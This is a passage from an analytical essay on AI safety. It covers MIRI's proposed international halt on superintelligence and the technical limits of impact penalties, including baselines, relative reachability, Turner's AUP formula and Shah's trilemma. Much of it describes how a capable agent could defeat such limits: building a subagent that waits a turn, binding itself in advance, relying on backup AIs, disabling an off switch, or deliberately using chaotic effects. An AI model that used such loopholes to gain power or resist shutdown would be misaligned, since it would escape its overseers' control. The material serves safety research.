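MIRI's *Summary* (2026) answers most of Yudkowsky's questions to Critch. A joint technical body would do the monitoring. Countries that tried to build superintelligence anyway could face sanctions, then targeted cyberattacks or military strikes if nothing else worked. Any state that used force would have to explain its reasons publicly, limit the damage and stop once the project had stopped. The proposal is close to Critch's pivotal process, but it specifies how force would be used.

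The agreement is also a clear alternative to a pivotal act by an AI. It is supposed to halt development before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research. An AI able to shut down every other project in the world would almost certainly be at least that capable, so the agreement would forbid it. The halt could last for decades, and MIRI wants people to use the time to research how to design superhuman minds safely.

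Coordination may fail or come too late. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement doesn't yet exist. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years. The longer governments wait, the more likely chips are to spread and AI is to speed up its own development, and either would make a halt harder to verify. Scher and colleagues also accept that the agreement would mean giving up useful technology and would create some risk of authoritarian control.

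The two leading countries would govern the agreement by unanimous consent, including for short-notice inspections, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own facilities. The draft partly accounts for this by having both countries also use their own intelligence services. A country could withdraw with a year's notice, and the other members would have to make sure it didn't keep the means to build superintelligence. That would be difficult if the country were China or the United States.

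MIRI replies that governments often lack the will for a policy until a sudden change, such as a near miss or a surge of public concern. It proposes starting with smaller steps, including advance notice of large training runs and joint tests of ways to verify limits. In autumn 2026, MIRI wrote that a global conversation had begun, after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, a series of incidents with rogue AI systems, and calls from AI company leaders and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown. It also published a memo arguing that China has signalled a willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. These are reasons to think an agreement is more likely than it was in 2022, but governments that are willing to talk may still refuse to let foreign inspectors into their data centres.

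If an agreement did hold, the world would be close to the situation in which Christiano thought low impact would be needed. Impact penalties might then be useful in the AI systems the agreement still allowed, none of which would have to carry out a pivotal act.

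## Can impact be measured without specifying human values?

An impact penalty requires a numerical measure of impact, whether the AI is carrying out a pivotal act or doing ordinary work. Much of the idea's appeal was that people could define this measure without describing what humans value.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) breaks every impact penalty down into three choices: a baseline, a measure d of how far the world is from that baseline, and the penalty's weight λ. If s is the actual state of the world and s′ is the baseline state, impact is I = d(s, s′). No value of λ can fix a bad measure, and a badly chosen λ can ruin the penalty even when the measure is good.

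A penalty on change should help because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a large change that nobody asked for is more likely to be bad than good. This is true of a kitchen, but less clearly true of the world just before a pivotal act, since the people planning the act think that world is heading for disaster.

### What to compare the world with

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent starts. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tested it in gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds made of squares. In one of them, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal on the other side. The agent can get there just as quickly without touching the dish. But at the start nobody had eaten the sushi, so with this baseline and a penalty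 for lost options, the agent knocked the dish off the belt to stop the person eating it. Krakovna and her co-authors call this interference.

Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is a world in which the AI never acts. It solves the sushi problem because the person eats the sushi in that world too. But this inaction baseline gives the AI a reason to undo its own work, a behavior known as offsetting.

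Suppose an agent has 20 steps and gets a reward of 50 for taking a vase off a conveyor belt, which it does at step 1. In the baseline, the vase falls off the end and breaks at step 4. The penalty λI is 1 for every step on which the vase's position or condition differs from the baseline. If the agent leaves the vase somewhere safe, it is penalized on all 20 steps. If it puts the vase back at step 2, the vase breaks at step 5, and from then on the world matches the baseline. The agent keeps its reward and is penalized on only four steps.

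Turner and colleagues' stepwise baseline removes this incentive. At each step, it compares the agent's action with pausing for that step. Taking the vase off the belt adds a penalty of 1. After that, leaving the vase alone is the same as pausing, so it adds no penalty, while putting the vase back adds another 1.

| Baseline | Leaves the vase safe | Puts it back on the belt |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never acts | 50 − 20 = 30 | 50 − 4 = 46 |
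| The agent pauses for the current step | 50 − 1 = 49 | 50 − 2 = 48 |

Krakovna and colleagues ran a version of this test with the same reward and number of steps. Several of their penalties made the agent rescue the vase and then put it back when used with the inaction baseline, but the agent always left the vase safe with the stepwise baseline.

Offsetting could be much worse outside a gridworld. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the world's death rate where it would have been. A pivotal act is an even harder case, because with this baseline the AI would incur a penalty for every day it kept a hostile AI from destroying the world.

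### Harm that arrives later

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed harm. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it hits the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing, so the agent is never penalized for breaking it.

The usual fix is to simulate what happens if the agent drops the vase and then does nothing, and compare that with what happens if it does nothing from the start. Turner and colleagues compared these futures at a single later moment, which still missed any harm after that moment. Krakovna and colleagues instead added up the differences over all later steps, giving less weight to more distant steps.

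Even this leaves a gap, as *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows with another example. An agent has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Suppose the penalty for a broken vase is 10. With the stepwise baseline, the agent receives this penalty when it opens the door, because the vase would break if it did nothing more. Closing the door doesn't remove the penalty. If the measure counts all changes, closing the door adds another 10, because it saves a vase that would now break by default. With the inaction baseline, the agent receives the penalty for the vase only if it leaves the door open.

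*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), a forum post by Krakovna, adds a more alarming case. An agent driving a car accelerates towards a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. It receives the penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. Similarly, an AI that released self-copying machines to destroy computer chips would receive the penalty for all their predicted damage on release, so the penalty would give it no reason to recall them.

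These examples changed Krakovna's mind about the stepwise baseline. She came to prefer the inaction baseline, combined with a task reward that protects the result. In the vase example, the agent could earn 3 for every step on which the vase is whole, instead of 50 for rescuing it. Leaving the vase safe would then score 20 × 3 − 20 = 40, and putting it back would score 4 × 3 − 4 = 8.

Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore real side effects. Some tasks also have no clear point of completion. An agent that keeps earning rewards after it has finished has a reason to avoid being switched off, which would be especially undesirable after a pivotal act.

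The reward would also have to cover all the good results that the agent might otherwise undo. That is easy for a vase, but for a cancer cure it includes everything people do with the extra years of life. When the host of AXRP raised this problem, Krakovna said she wasn't sure that designers could specify so much.

Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal model instead. The agent would be free to undo its preparations, such as opening a door, but not the consequences of reaching its goal. This would protect the cancer patients. But if a successful pivotal act also caused a famine, the famine would also be a consequence of reaching the goal, so the agent would have to leave it alone.

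Doing nothing also isn't always safe, or even well defined. If an agent driving along a winding road pauses, the car crashes. Spilling coffee over the passengers adds no damage compared with a crash, so the agent can do it without penalty. The simulated futures have a similar fault. An agent that jumps can't plan its landing, because the simulation has it do nothing after the jump. The inaction baseline avoids some of these problems, but becomes less relevant the longer the agent works. After ten years, designers would be comparing the world with a guess about how that decade would have gone without the agent.

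Krakovna said on the AXRP podcast that none of the baselines satisfied her and that there might be no good answer. Researchers still use the stepwise baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), for example, uses it and penalises only changes for the worse.

### Counting what the agent can still reach

Even with a perfect baseline, designers would need a way to measure the difference. Krakovna and her co-authors' proposal, relative reachability, counts the states of the world that the agent can no longer reach, or can reach only more slowly. Let R(x; y) be how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. It is 1 if the agent is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and γⁿ if the quickest route takes n steps. (In an uncertain world, it is the best expected value of γⁿ.) With |S| states in total,

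I = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0), summed over all states y

Because of the maximum, only losses count. Suppose a room contains two vases, each either whole or broken, and a broken vase can't be mended. If we ignore the agent's position, the room has four possible states. Let γ be 0.9, and let breaking a vase take one step. In the baseline, both vases are whole.

| State y | From the baseline | After breaking the left vase | Loss |
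|---|---|---|---|
| Both whole | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the left broken | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the right broken | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Both broken | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0 |

The total loss is 1.9, so I is 1.9/4, or about 0.48. If the agent breaks both vases, I rises to 0.7. If it breaks only the left one but could mend it in ten steps, I falls to about 0.31. The measure depends on both how much the agent breaks and how hard the damage is to repair.

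A cruder measure depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline state. It gives the maximum penalty for breaking either one vase or two, so an agent that has to break one has no reason to spare the other. In a gridworld where the agent had to move a box to reach its goal, this measure let it push the box into a corner permanently. With relative reachability, the agent took a longer route and pushed the box to a place where it could still be moved.

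AUP uses a similar formula, but it measures attainable utilities for a set of auxiliary rewards instead of reachable states, and it usually penalizes gains as well as losses. In a test with an off switch and the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalized for all changes left it alone. But penalizing all changes also discourages improvements.

Relative reachability treats every state alike, which makes it look free of human values but also gives strange results. In a room where a vase is either whole or broken and a person is either alive or dead, there are four possible states. If γ is 1, meaning that delays don't matter, breaking the vase puts two of them out of reach. Killing the person does too, so both actions have an impact of 0.5.

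Designers could describe the person in more detail. If they distinguish a thousand conditions the person could be in while alive, killing the person removes nearly all the states, while breaking the vase still removes half. But they could also distinguish a thousand ways to paint the vase. To get a sensible answer, they have to decide which details matter, which requires consulting human values.

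Krakovna accepts this. She wants the description to be as coarse as possible while still capturing differences people care about. It would include a vase's colour, for example, but not the positions of its molecules. She hoped an AI trained to do household tasks would learn such a description by itself, though she hadn't tried it. She and her co-authors also suggested giving some states more weight than others and learning the weights from human feedback.

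Krakovna and colleagues (2020) give a better reason for preserving options. Side effects matter because somebody may later want the agent to do a different task in the same place, such as putting flowers in the vase. In worlds without chance events, this idea creates the same incentives as relative reachability. They also give a precise test for interference. A method passes if an agent with no task does best by doing nothing. They proved that their method passes in worlds without chance events, but couldn't extend the result to worlds with them.

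Calculating impact exactly is infeasible for anything much larger than a gridworld. Thirty objects with two conditions each have over a billion possible states, and about a billion billion pairs of states to compare. *Conservative Agency* and later work on AUP avoid listing every state by using a limited set of auxiliary rewards, but designers must choose those rewards. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) concludes that impact measures remain limited to fairly simple environments, partly because they require observable states.

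### When the AI knows more

A more capable AI can predict more of its own effects, which makes several measures worse. Yudkowsky's moon example showed this for a measure that counts disturbed objects. Measures based on size have a similar problem. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's example, in which an AI works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will noticeably alter the orbits of the planets in a billion years. Killing every human would displace a trivial amount of mass in comparison.

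Because weather is chaotic, almost anything an AI does will eventually change it, and a measure based on the movement of air will count all of that change. Suppose any action therefore has an impact of 1,000, while deliberately steering a hurricane into a city has an impact of 1,001. If the task is worth 1 and the penalty is λ times the impact, the AI will do nothing unless λ is below 0.001. But at any λ that low, steering the hurricane adds less than 0.001 to the penalty, so the penalty barely restrains the AI.

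Lindner and colleagues point out that this problem gets worse as the AI gets better at prediction. Making the AI worse at prediction wouldn't solve the problem, because it needs to foresee its side effects to avoid them. An impact measure that ignored chaotic effects would also be unsafe, because the AI could then use them on purpose. In an example Krakovna discussed on AXRP, an AI gives Charlie apricots for breakfast instead of biscuits because it has worked out that this will change how Charlie votes.

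They suggest returning to Armstrong and Levinstein's idea of comparing probabilities instead of two particular futures. Next year's weather is about equally uncertain whether or not an AI moves a box today, so moving the box would count as having little impact. As of 2021, they knew of no method that did this in practice. The approach would also rely on the AI's ignorance, because the better the AI could forecast the weather, the more its small actions would change the forecast.

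An AI might also reduce its measured impact by taking control of whatever would otherwise differ from the baseline. Yudkowsky imagined one AI that alters its programmers' minds so that they behave as they would have without it, and another that spreads across galaxies to keep everything in its expected place. A third uses its first task to install a weather-control system, so that its later tasks disturb the weather less. All three would be enormous changes by any ordinary standard, but they follow the same logic as knocking the sushi off the belt. Tests on a weaker system wouldn't reveal these strategies, because they become possible only once the AI is powerful enough.

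### Shah's trilemma

Turner once listed what a good impact measure should do. It should work with any goal, in any environment and however the agent represents the world, and it shouldn't depend on human values. It should capture a concept so natural that aliens would recognise it, and an agent that follows it should have reasons that make sense from the agent's own point of view. It should penalise larger and less reversible effects more heavily.

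The measure should never make the agent harder to correct, and it should penalise plans that become dangerous if someone switches the agent off halfway, such as juggling bombs. It should give the agent no reason to offset its work, to stop other people from changing things, or to get them to cause damage on its behalf. Before turning the agent on, people should know how much impact the measure allows. The agent should have no incentive to escape the measure or to build a successor without it. The measure should be practical to compute, and people should be able to trust it without listing every way it could fail.

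Turner left human values out of his impact measure because he thought people would need one mainly in case their attempt to teach an AI those values failed. A measure that relied on the same attempt would probably fail too.

Rohin Shah replied that the list did not require the AI to be able to do useful work. Suppose u is at most 1 and doing nothing scores 0. A penalty of 2 on everything except doing nothing would keep the AI idle forever, yet Shah thought it would satisfy almost the whole list. He made the same point about a constant penalty of 1.01 in a comment under *towards a new impact measure*, Turner's post on AUP. He thought it failed only the requirement that impact be a natural concept.

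Shah wanted an impact measure that would by itself rule out every extinction scenario while still letting AI do most of what people already used it for. He doubted that a measure could do this without reference to human values. He thought that limiting impact defined without them would either fail to prevent some catastrophe or stop the AI from doing anything useful.

His example was AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. People could have cared so much about human superiority at games that AlphaGo's victory would have been a catastrophe. A measure that doesn't take values into account must treat AlphaGo the same way in that world as in ours, so it either permits a catastrophe there or blocks harmless work here.

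Turner answered that human goals aren't so fragile. He argued that an AI that wins at Go leaves people able to pursue nearly everything they want, including beating it by switching it off. He asked for an example of a terrible scenario with low objective impact and said he had not seen one yet. The reply was Christiano's account of a gradual loss of control.

This is a fairly convincing answer to the AlphaGo example. A measure has to protect only the values people have, rather than every imaginable set of values, and most human values do depend on keeping options open. But that last point is itself a claim about human values, and the measure is safe only if the claim is true. Designers can still hope to need only a short, general claim about values instead of a full description.

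Even the short claim has exceptions. One commenter suggested that people might want an AI never to cause extreme suffering, even in a computer simulation. Turner agreed that AUP does nothing about suffering inside the AI's own computations, and regarded this as a separate problem.

Turner later narrowed his position in the comments under Vika's post, distinguishing between stopping an AI from seizing power and stopping it from causing ordinary side effects. He thought a clean solution to the first problem, if there is one, wouldn't need detailed information about what people care about, but that preventing side effects would, because an AI has to know whether running over a cat is worse than running over a pigeon. His own measure also wouldn't register broken vases on the other side of the planet, since breaking them doesn't change what the AI can do.

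An example from Lindner and colleagues supports this concession. An AI runs a chemical plant and pays a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose two reactions make the same amount of the product, but one releases ten tonnes of oxygen as waste and the other releases five tonnes of poison. For any λ above zero, the AI either chooses the poison or shuts the plant down. If it found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, the penalty would discourage that too.

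Turner defended AUP's usefulness by arguing that nobody had named a goal it couldn't pursue in some low-impact way, and that ruling out some methods doesn't rule out the goal. This is reasonable for making paperclips but much less so for a pivotal act, which has to take away other people's ability to build dangerous AI whatever method the AI uses. A measure that didn't register such a large loss of options would be too weak to trust, but if it did register the loss, somebody would again have to exempt the good consequences.

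Later researchers have mostly accepted some reliance on human values. By 2021, Krakovna largely agreed with Shah that an impact measure couldn't be useful without them. The scores in Overman and Bayati's penalty reflect whatever the overseers value.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* goes further and defines catastrophe in terms of human preferences. It compares what people get from an AI with what they would get if nobody deployed it, and also with a simple course of events unrelated to their preferences, such as a world whose state changes at random. Suppose the world without the AI has a value of 100 and the random world has a value of 0. A robot that breaks a vase might lower the value to 99.99, which is harmful but not catastrophic. An AI that lowers it to 20 has removed 80% of what made the world good for people.

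The definition is a tool for analysing risks, so it doesn't require anyone to write the preferences down. But the baseline of deploying nothing is a problem for a pivotal act. If another AI is about to destroy the world, the value of deploying nothing may already be close to 0, so an AI that took over the world itself would hardly count as making things worse.

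## Can a capable agent gain power without paying the penalty?

Even after designers choose a measure of power, the agent could become more powerful while its measured power stays the same. A household robot would probably never find a way to do this, but a superintelligent AI under a penalty has a strong incentive to look for one. In 2020, Turner looked for such loopholes in AUP and revised the formula to close them. One loophole, in which the agent builds a subagent, remained after all the revisions.

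### The original formula

Turner and colleagues have the designers supply a set of auxiliary rewards, R₁, R₂ and so on. At each step, the agent compares a possible action a with doing nothing for that step, written ∅. Impact is

I(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ\*(s, a) − Qᵢ\*(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ\*(s, ∅), with both sums over all the auxiliary rewards

and the agent's reward for the step becomes R(s, a) − λI(s, a).

Qᵢ\*(s, a) is how well the agent could do at auxiliary reward i if it took action a now and pursued that reward from then on. The upper sum is the total change in its attainable utilities, with the vertical bars making gains and losses count equally. The lower sum is what the agent could attain after a pause. Dividing by it keeps the penalty the same if all the auxiliary rewards are doubled. Adding a positive constant to the rewards would still shrink the penalty, because only the lower sum would grow.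 Designers may therefore prefer to divide by the penalty for some mild action.

The division also makes λ easier to interpret. If an action ends the episode, the agent can attain nothing afterwards, so I is 1. An agent that earns 1 for finishing a level therefore receives 1 − λ after the penalty, so it never finishes if λ is above 1.

The penalty has to count gains in attainable utility as well as losses. Otherwise it wouldn't discourage an agent from hiding from its operators, since an agent that hides can attain more than one that they have switched off. In the post that introduced AUP, Turner imagines a robot in a row of three squares, with an auxiliary reward for being in each. The robot thinks there is a 95% chance that someone will switch it off. If it disables the switch, its average attainable utility rises by 0.95. That version of AUP divides the change by the impact of a small reference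 action, which is 0.5 here, so the penalty is 1.9. The robot leaves the switch alone because the task is worth at most 1.

Comparing the agent's action with a single pause can miss this gain. In a gridworld that Turner and colleagues call Correction, the agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables its off switch. If it pauses on the first step, it can still disable the switch on the second, so disabling it at once hardly changes what the agent can attain. When the only auxiliary reward is for staying on, they calculate a penalty of 1 before scaling, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at their discount factor. They fix this by simulating several steps ahead, as with the falling vase, so that the agent compares disabling the switch with a future in which the agent has already shut down.

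### Turner's four repairs

Suppose a robot earns R = 1 for each paperclip it makes, with γ = 0.9. On each step it can pause, make one clip with its only machine, or build a second machine. It can also melt the machine down into three clips, after which it can never make another clip. With two machines it can make two clips per step, for a total discounted reward of 20. Building the second machine is the best plan, so V\* at the start is 0.9 × 20 = 18, and Q\* for pausing is 0.9 × 18 = 16.2.

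Turner starts with a single auxiliary reward of 1 for every step on which the agent is active. This tracks power quite well, because an agent that gathers resources, evades shutdown or takes over the world will usually survive for longer. But a superintelligent agent could build a machine that watches its behaviour and, whenever the agent seems to be pursuing survival alone, intervenes to keep its chances of survival at their original level. The agent's measured ability to survive would then stay the same, however much power it gained for its real goal.

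To close this loophole, Turner uses the agent's own reward R as the only auxiliary reward. Power is useful to the agent because it helps the agent get more R, and the agent can't become better able to get R without raising the measure of that ability. The agent actually maximises R minus a penalty, but it can never attain more of this than of R, so a limit on how much R it can attain also limits how much of the penalised reward it can attain.

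The new version penalizes the robot for doing its job. Making a clip leaves the robot no more powerful than pausing does, but Q\* includes the reward for the clip itself. Turner therefore ignores the current step's reward and compares only V\* in the states that follow.

The scaling also needs to change, because the agent's attainable reward after a pause grows as it becomes more powerful, and dividing by that reward shrinks the penalty. Turner also thinks the last gains in attainable utility are the most dangerous. An agent might raise its attainable utility from 0.5 to 0.9 by being more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions, but getting from 0.9 to 0.99 probably involves taking power away from people. He therefore divides by V\*(s) − Q\*(s, ∅), the attainable reward the agent loses by pausing for one step, which means that an agent that would lose nothing by pausing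 must pause.

Finally, Turner removes the penalty for losses. Cautious plans often leave an agent less able to pursue R than it could have been, and he doesn't want to discourage them. If s′ is the state after action a and s″ is the state after a pause, the final measure is

I(s, a) = max(E[V\*(s′)] − E[V\*(s″)], 0) / (V\*(s) − Q\*(s, ∅))

The table gives I for the paperclip robot after each repair.

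| Action | Own reward R | Current reward ignored | Divided by cost of pausing | Gains only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a clip | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build a second machine | 0.11 | 0.12 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Melt the machine down | 0.81 | 1.11 | 10 | 0 |

In the last column, the second machine's impact is (20 − 18)/(18 − 16.2) = 1.11. The robot scores 10 if it makes one clip per step forever. If it builds the second machine, it is penalized once and scores 18 − 1.11λ. At λ = 8 that is about 9.1, so the robot keeps making clips with one machine, as Turner would want. Below λ = 7.2, it builds the second machine.

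The necessary λ depends heavily on how patient the robot is. Turner notes that the penalty for a step is generally no more than λ (in this example it is λ/γ). But the benefits of power can last much longer than one step. At γ = 0.99, the robot would build the second machine unless λ were above 97.

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger pointed out that ignoring the current reward is safe only if it is safe for the agent to pursue R greedily for one step. If the robot could turn every car in a city into paperclips with a single action, it would collect the whole reward at once and incur no penalty. This may be tolerable if each action is as small as moving an arm, but it is much less so if the agent's actions include sending instructions to a thousand factories.

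### The off-switch test

Turner checked the final formula in Correction. The agent disabled the switch and finished the level for any λ up to 1 with the original formula and its one-step comparison, but only for λ up to 0.125 with the final formula. This big improvement is less encouraging than it looks because of the reason for it.

Turner explains that the penalty in the final formula comes from following the best policy for R on the way to finishing the level. Finishing the level isn't itself penalised. Suppose a task takes nine steps of preparation and gives a reward of 1 on the tenth. Each step of preparation brings the reward one step closer than a pause would, so it raises V\*. After dividing by the value lost by pausing, each step has a penalty of λ/γ, whether the agent is walking across a room or seizing a power station. With γ close to 1, the total penalty is about 9λ, so the agent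 does nothing if λ is above about 1/9 and takes the fastest route if λ is lower. By the same reasoning, a threshold of 0.125 is about what one would expect for a route with eight such steps.

In Correction, the agent can't reach the goal without disabling the switch, so the best result is for it to leave the level unfinished. An agent that never did anything would also pass. More generally, Krakovna, crediting Shah, thought the final formula would probably either make the agent do nothing or let it simply maximise R, depending on λ. She wanted a test in which an agent could put a strawberry on a plate, put it there while also taking over the world, or do nothing. The formula would pass if some value of λ made the agent put the strawberry on the plate without taking over the world.

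Shah also doubted the idea behind the formula. Turner had compared it to telling a factory manager to make a lot of paperclips this month without increasing production capacity. Shah asked whether the manager could repair broken machines, make the staff work longer hours, or reduce defects by buying different steel. He also asked what it would mean to work on curing cancer without becoming more able to cure it. Shah argued that an agent that mustn't improve its prospects of getting R can only take whatever R is available immediately, which makes it nearly useless. Turner still thought there was a natural distinction here, since making ten clips a day is clearly different from doing so after taking over the planet, but he agreed that his equations didn't capture it as well as he would like.

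Krakovna also objected that using R as its own auxiliary reward gives up protection against ordinary side effects. Turner replied that he was trying to stop a superintelligent agent from seizing power, and that anyone who wanted to prevent smaller side effects as well would still have to solve that problem. Krakovna wasn't sure that a superintelligent AI would do most of its damage by seizing power. She imagined one that earns its reward by designing viruses in a laboratory. The formula would penalise it for reading a biology textbook, because that makes it better at the job, but not for letting a virus escape and kill most life on Earth.

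### A subagent that waits one turn

A commenter called Ofer first noticed a more serious loophole. In a simple version, an agent has a 100-step plan to seize control. It builds a device that will delay it by one step at the end unless it pauses along the way. At every step, the agent can expect the same result whether it continues or pauses, because it will lose one step either way. Under the formula, continuing therefore produces no gain. The agent never pauses, loses one step to the device and takes control.

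Armstrong developed this into a general objection based on subagents. The original formula, which uses separate auxiliary rewards, is easier to defeat. The agent writes a program, then builds a subagent around it. The program makes the subagent watch what the agent does next. If the agent starts to pursue one of the auxiliary rewards, the subagent takes itself apart. Otherwise the subagent is free to pursue R by any means.

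The agent predicts that the subagent would disappear as soon as the agent started to pursue any auxiliary reward. The agent's attainable utilities are therefore the same as if it had paused, so building the subagent has an impact of zero. The agent then does nothing forever, which also has an impact of zero because the formula now compares pausing with pausing.

Turner hoped that using R itself would prevent this, because a subagent that kept the agent from becoming better at R would also seem to deprive it of R. But the subagent can collect R on the agent's behalf, and it only has to hold the agent back for one turn. Suppose the subagent takes three turns to build. The agent programs it to wait a turn if it is finished on time, and to start work at once if it is finished one turn late.

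| Turn | If the agent keeps building | If the agent pauses on turn 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writes the program | Pauses |
| 2 | Builds | Writes the program |
| 3 | Finishes the subagent | Builds |
| 4 | The subagent waits and holds the agent still | Finishes the subagent |
| 5 onwards | The subagent maximises R | The subagent maximises R |

The subagent starts to maximise R on turn 5 in both cases, so E[V\*(s′)] − E[V\*(s″)] is zero on turn 1. The difference is also zero on turns 2 and 3, because a pause on either would also delay completion until turn 4. From turn 4 the agent only pauses. Without ever incurring a penalty, it has created a subagent that may be powerful enough to take over the world. It lost one turn of reward by waiting.

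The rule about free pauses complicates this a little. If building the subagent were the best plan for R, the agent would lose nothing by pausing on turn 2, and Turner's rule would force it to pause. Armstrong assumes only that building is close to the best plan. Some slightly better action would then have to be available on each turn, and he doesn't specify what it would be. This is a gap in the argument, but it would be unwise to rely on a superintelligent agent failing to find such an action. Turner treats the problem as unsolved.

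### Giving up options in advance

More generally, Armstrong argues that an agent can change what V\* means by restricting its own future actions. V\* measures what the agent could do if it acted as well as possible, so the agent can lower it by making some actions impossible. Armstrong mentions Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. An agent could similarly make itself unable to use its power for anything the penalty measures, and still use it for R.

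He illustrates this with a gridworld that has a blue button and a red one. The agent earns R by pressing the blue button. The red button has nothing to do with the task, and the only auxiliary reward is for pressing it. The baseline is a world in which the agent never acts. The agent starts eight moves from the red button, so it incurs a penalty if it gets any closer. The short corridor to the blue button passes by the red one, so the agent has to take a 28-move detour.

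A subagent could go down the short corridor and press the blue button in nine moves. If the subagent is programmed not to press the red button and to ignore any order to do so, the agent is still eight moves from pressing the red button. The subagent's walk therefore incurs no penalty, and the agent should build the subagent if that takes fewer than 19 turns. The rule against being able to press the red button then only prevents pressing it. If the agent could lock its own legs so that they only went straight ahead, it could walk past the red button itself and wouldn't need a subagent.

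An obvious remedy is to count the subagent's abilities too, but the measure would then need to recognise subagents. Armstrong replaces the subagent in his example with a boulder that rolls down the corridor and lands on the blue button. It makes little sense to ask how well the boulder could pursue the red button if it tried. But a program that can't be changed may determine a subagent's path just as firmly as momentum determines the boulder's. If the measure instead counted the abilities of everything in the world, it would include people's abilities and give the AI a reason to stop people from becoming more capable.

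In Armstrong's examples with the never-acts baseline, subagents mostly defeated the penalty for gains but not the penalty for losses. Suppose the agent can make a subagent mobile only by giving it the agent's own legs. Without legs, the agent can no longer reach the red button, so it is penalized unless the subagent will still take orders. Armstrong hadn't expected half of AUP to keep working. But the penalty for gains is the half meant to prevent a takeover, and it is the only half left in Turner's final formula.

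### AIs that back each other up

An agent may not have to build anything if another AI is ready to do the same work. In Armstrong's example, two AIs share a task that either could finish alone, so each has almost no measured impact.

Turner's final formula has the same weakness. Suppose the paperclip robot has a partner that will build the second machine on any step when the robot doesn't. The workshop ends up with two machines whatever the robot does, so V\* is 20 either way and the robot incurs no penalty for building. The partner can reason the same way about the robot.

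Yudkowsky adds that an AI could create this situation on purpose. While carrying out one order, it builds a backup that shares the work. Together they take the same steps the first would have taken alone, so the backup seems to add no impact. When the next order arrives, each can count on the other to do the work, and neither has much measured impact from then on.

Designers could make the AI responsible for how the backup affects later tasks. But an AI that tries to keep its impact low across many tasks might persuade its programmers to give it easier orders, or install the weather-control system that Yudkowsky imagined. People may also want backups for good reasons. A group planning a pivotal act would hardly want it to depend on a single machine, but running two copies of the AI for reliability could make both penalties almost meaningless.

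### Attempts at repair

Turner hoped that designers could find a safe λ by starting high and lowering it slowly. He thought the penalty only had to be perhaps ten times as large for catastrophic plans as for the most impactful reasonable one. Suppose a reasonable plan has u = 0.2 and I = 1, and a takeover has u = 1 and I = 10. The AI does nothing until λ falls below 0.2, when it carries out the reasonable plan. It prefers the takeover only when λ is below about 0.09, so careful operators would have plenty of time to stop. This method fails with the subagent because its measured impact is zero, which makes the penalty zero at every λ.

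One reader worried about a plan in which an AI gives up its chance to colonise distant galaxies in return for total control of the Milky Way. The most it could attain might not rise, even though it would have complete control over people. Turner answered that designers can cap the reward, and that reasonable plans would probably still appear at a higher λ than such a catastrophe. He wasn't sure what would happen if reasonable plans had very little chance of earning any reward.

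An earlier proposal by Turner, intent verification, might catch some tricks. It would impose a prohibitive penalty on any action that didn't improve the AI's prospects of achieving its main goal compared with doing nothing. The device that makes pausing and continuing equally good would fail this check. But under the original formula, a subagent could equalise the auxiliary rewards and still improve the agent's prospects for R. The check also conflicts with the final formula, which penalises the improvements that the check requires of every action. Only actions that yield reward immediately would avoid both penalties, so Shah's objection would apply again.

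Looking further ahead doesn't solve the problem either. If the measure always assumes that the agent will follow some fixed policy for the next few steps, the subagent can behave well while the agent follows that policy and act freely once the agent does something else. This trick fails if the fixed policy is to do nothing, because the agent actually does nothing after building the subagent, so the subagent can't tell the assumed behavior from the real behavior. The subagent then has to observe some limits, much as it does with the never-acts baseline. But it can still become very powerful, and the never-acts baseline brings back the incentive for an agent to undo its own work.

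Nayebi's requirement that subagents share the original agent's objectives would help if designers could enforce it, but they would first have to decide what counts as a subagent.

Turner's main reply to Armstrong was that critics had often said some problem doomed AUP, but the problem had usually turned out to be a design flaw he could fix. He therefore expected to get around this one too, though he accepted that it had survived many repairs and that this was evidence it was harder. A reader answered that the same history was just as good a reason to expect an endless series of problems and patches. The reader's interpretation seems safer for a superintelligent agent, which needs only one loophole.

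Turner basically agreed with Armstrong about self-restriction, and later said there was a significant chance that Armstrong was right about the whole approach. He also thought it quite possible that no simple, airtight formula would capture doing a task without gaining power. Armstrong hoped that AUP could work for superintelligent agents but expected it wouldn't. These posts treat reward functions as specifying an agent's goals, and Turner has since attached a note to them calling that a misconception.

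Shah still liked the original version with auxiliary rewards. He thought it measured power well and failed only in very strange circumstances or when an agent was trying hard to defeat it. That could make it useful for AI systems that can't design a subagent of this kind. It is less useful for a pivotal act, because the AI in Yudkowsky's main example is built to design new machinery.

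## Do limits on impact hold in trained systems?

Armstrong's loophole requires an agent that can design another agent. Researchers have mostly tested impact penalties on much weaker systems, to see whether a penalty prevents side effects without stopping the agent from doing its task, and whether an agent trained with a limit stays within it in situations that training didn't cover.

### Random goals in small worlds

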